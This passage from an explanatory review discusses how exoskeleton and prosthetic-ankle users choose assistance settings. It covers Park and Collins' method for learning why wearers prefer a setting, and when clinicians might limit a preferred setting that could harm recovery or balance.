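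A flat region also makes it hard for wearers to choose based on energy use. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the differences may have been too small to feel. In *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?*, Medrano, Thomas and Rouse (2022) note that exoskeletons consistently make walking 10% to 15% more efficient but remain confined to the laboratory. They argue that people will adopt exoskeletons only if the benefit is perceptible.

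Wearers may also notice losses that the energy score does not measure. Schäfer and colleagues used a short questionnaire to measure sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of one's own movements. The average score was 0.80 out of 1 with no torque and 0.49 with the preferred assistance. All the participants were new to exoskeletons, so some of this feeling might return with practice. The researchers did not ask about other assisted settings, so it is unclear whether a different torque pattern would have saved energy while letting people feel more in control.

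Clites and colleagues studied an artificial foot with adjustable ankle stiffness. Seven people with a below-knee amputation turned an unmarked dial until the stiffness felt right. Their energy use did not change measurably when the researchers made the ankle up to 30% softer or stiffer, so energy probably had little to do with their choice. Of 25 measures of how people walked, only the similarity between the movements of the artificial and natural ankles was best near the preferred stiffness. People walked more slowly over ground when the ankle was softer than they liked.

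### Learning why a wearer prefers a setting

When a wearer prefers one setting to another, the device learns which setting to use but not why. If an engineer replaces the motors or limits the torque, the wearer may have to repeat the comparisons. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) try to learn the reason for the preference. They have tested their method only on simulated users with abstract settings and outcomes, not on an exoskeleton or any other physical device.

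The method trains two models at once. The forward model predicts how a setting $\tau$ will affect the person, as a list of outcomes $\phi$ such as energy use or fatigue. (This $\tau$ is unrelated to the time lag above.) The inverse model estimates the reward $r(\phi)$ that the person gives to those outcomes, learning from the person's choices through the noisily rational model.

In each round, the person tries a new setting and chooses between it and the previous one. The measured outcomes improve the forward model, and the person's choice improves the inverse model. At the end, the method picks the setting whose predicted outcomes have the highest expected reward.

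Suppose a strong setting on an ankle exoskeleton saves a wearer 14% of their energy and scores 6 out of 10 for steadiness, while a mild one saves 8% and scores 9. The wearer's reward is the percentage saved plus $w$ times the steadiness score. If they choose the mild setting and the choice isn't a mistake, $8 + 9w$ must be greater than $14 + 6w$, so $w$ is above 2. Now they switch to a hip exoskeleton, where one setting saves 12% with a steadiness of 7 and another saves 9% with a steadiness of 9. The second is better for anyone with $w$ above 1.5, so the device can choose it without asking the wearer. It still needs a new forward model, because the old one predicts only what the ankle exoskeleton does.

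Separating outcomes from rewards could also explain why new users come to want more torque. They may care about the same things as before but benefit more from the torque as they learn to walk with it. Park and Collins simulate this learning and give recent measurements more weight in the forward model. They do not test what happens when a person starts to care about something else, because the simulated users' rewards never change.

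The method chooses each new setting by estimating how much the result would reduce uncertainty about comparisons it cannot yet predict. Park and Collins compared this with random choice and with a standard rule that selects the comparison most informative about the reward. The table shows how many comparisons each rule needed before the inverse model was wrong about only one preference in ten.

| How the method chose the next setting | Comparisons needed | Time at 2 minutes each |
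|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Most informative about the reward | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Park and Collins' rule | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Nearly 14 hours of walking is too much for most people, especially someone who tires easily. But the test included many pairs of outcomes that the simulated user valued almost equally. On pairs with larger differences, which probably matter most to a wearer, the new rule reached the same accuracy after about 50 comparisons, or 100 minutes.

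After 1,000 comparisons, the inverse model mispredicted 6.4% to 7.7% of preferences across four kinds of simulated user. The loss from the gap averaged between 0.05 and 0.09, close to the smallest difference in the easier test, 0.08. No figure exists yet for real wearers, because researchers cannot look up their true rewards.

Errors rose sharply when Park and Collins left out outcomes that the simulated user cared about, but only modestly when they added irrelevant ones. They therefore advise including any outcome that is moderately likely to matter. That may be hard with an exoskeleton, because breathing equipment measures energy use well but no comparable instrument measures how steady or in control the wearer feels.

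### When a preferred setting may harm the wearer

A setting that feels good could be bad for the wearer's health or recovery. Suppose a person who has had a stroke prefers that an exoskeleton do most of the lifting of a weak leg. This might slow their recovery if the leg needs practice. Measuring energy use would not reveal the problem, because the setting would probably also save energy. A therapist would have to measure something closer to recovery, such as how fast the person walks after taking the device off.

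Clites and colleagues write that researchers do not know whether people prefer settings that are "good for them" in the long term. Their results are mildly reassuring, because people preferred a stiffness that made their two ankles move more alike and did not slow their walking. But they tested each person over only two sessions, which is too short to detect joint damage or a change in recovery.

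Experts do not necessarily choose better settings than wearers do. *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists* reports that prosthetists, who fit artificial limbs, preferred ankles 26% stiffer than the wearers did. The prosthetists could see the foot slap the ground when the ankle was too soft, while the wearers could feel the impact when it was too stiff. The researchers had no independent measure of the best stiffness, so they declined to say which group was right.

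The case for overriding a preference is stronger when the wearer cannot feel the harm or has not yet experienced it. People usually tune an exoskeleton while walking steadily on a treadmill, so an engineer can learn little from their choices about how well they would recover from a stumble. *More isn’t always better* tested ten healthy young adults on a floor that moved suddenly and found that higher ankle torque did not consistently improve their balance. A new user who asks for more torque might therefore be more comfortable on a treadmill but no safer on a bus. If tests showed that high torque made that person more likely to fall, the engineer would have good reason to limit it.

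The wearer can still choose within such a limit. Schäfer and colleagues propose letting people find a range of settings they like, then briefly measuring their energy use to fine-tune the device within that range. For safety, the reverse order makes more sense, with clinicians first ruling out harmful settings and the wearer then choosing among the rest. Adding a health penalty to the reward would protect the wearer less reliably, because enough comfort could outweigh it.

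Park and Collins' method would not provide this protection by itself. It can include joint loading among its outcomes, but it uses the wearer's choices to estimate how much that loading matters. Someone who cannot feel the load will choose as if it did not matter, so the method will give it almost no weight.
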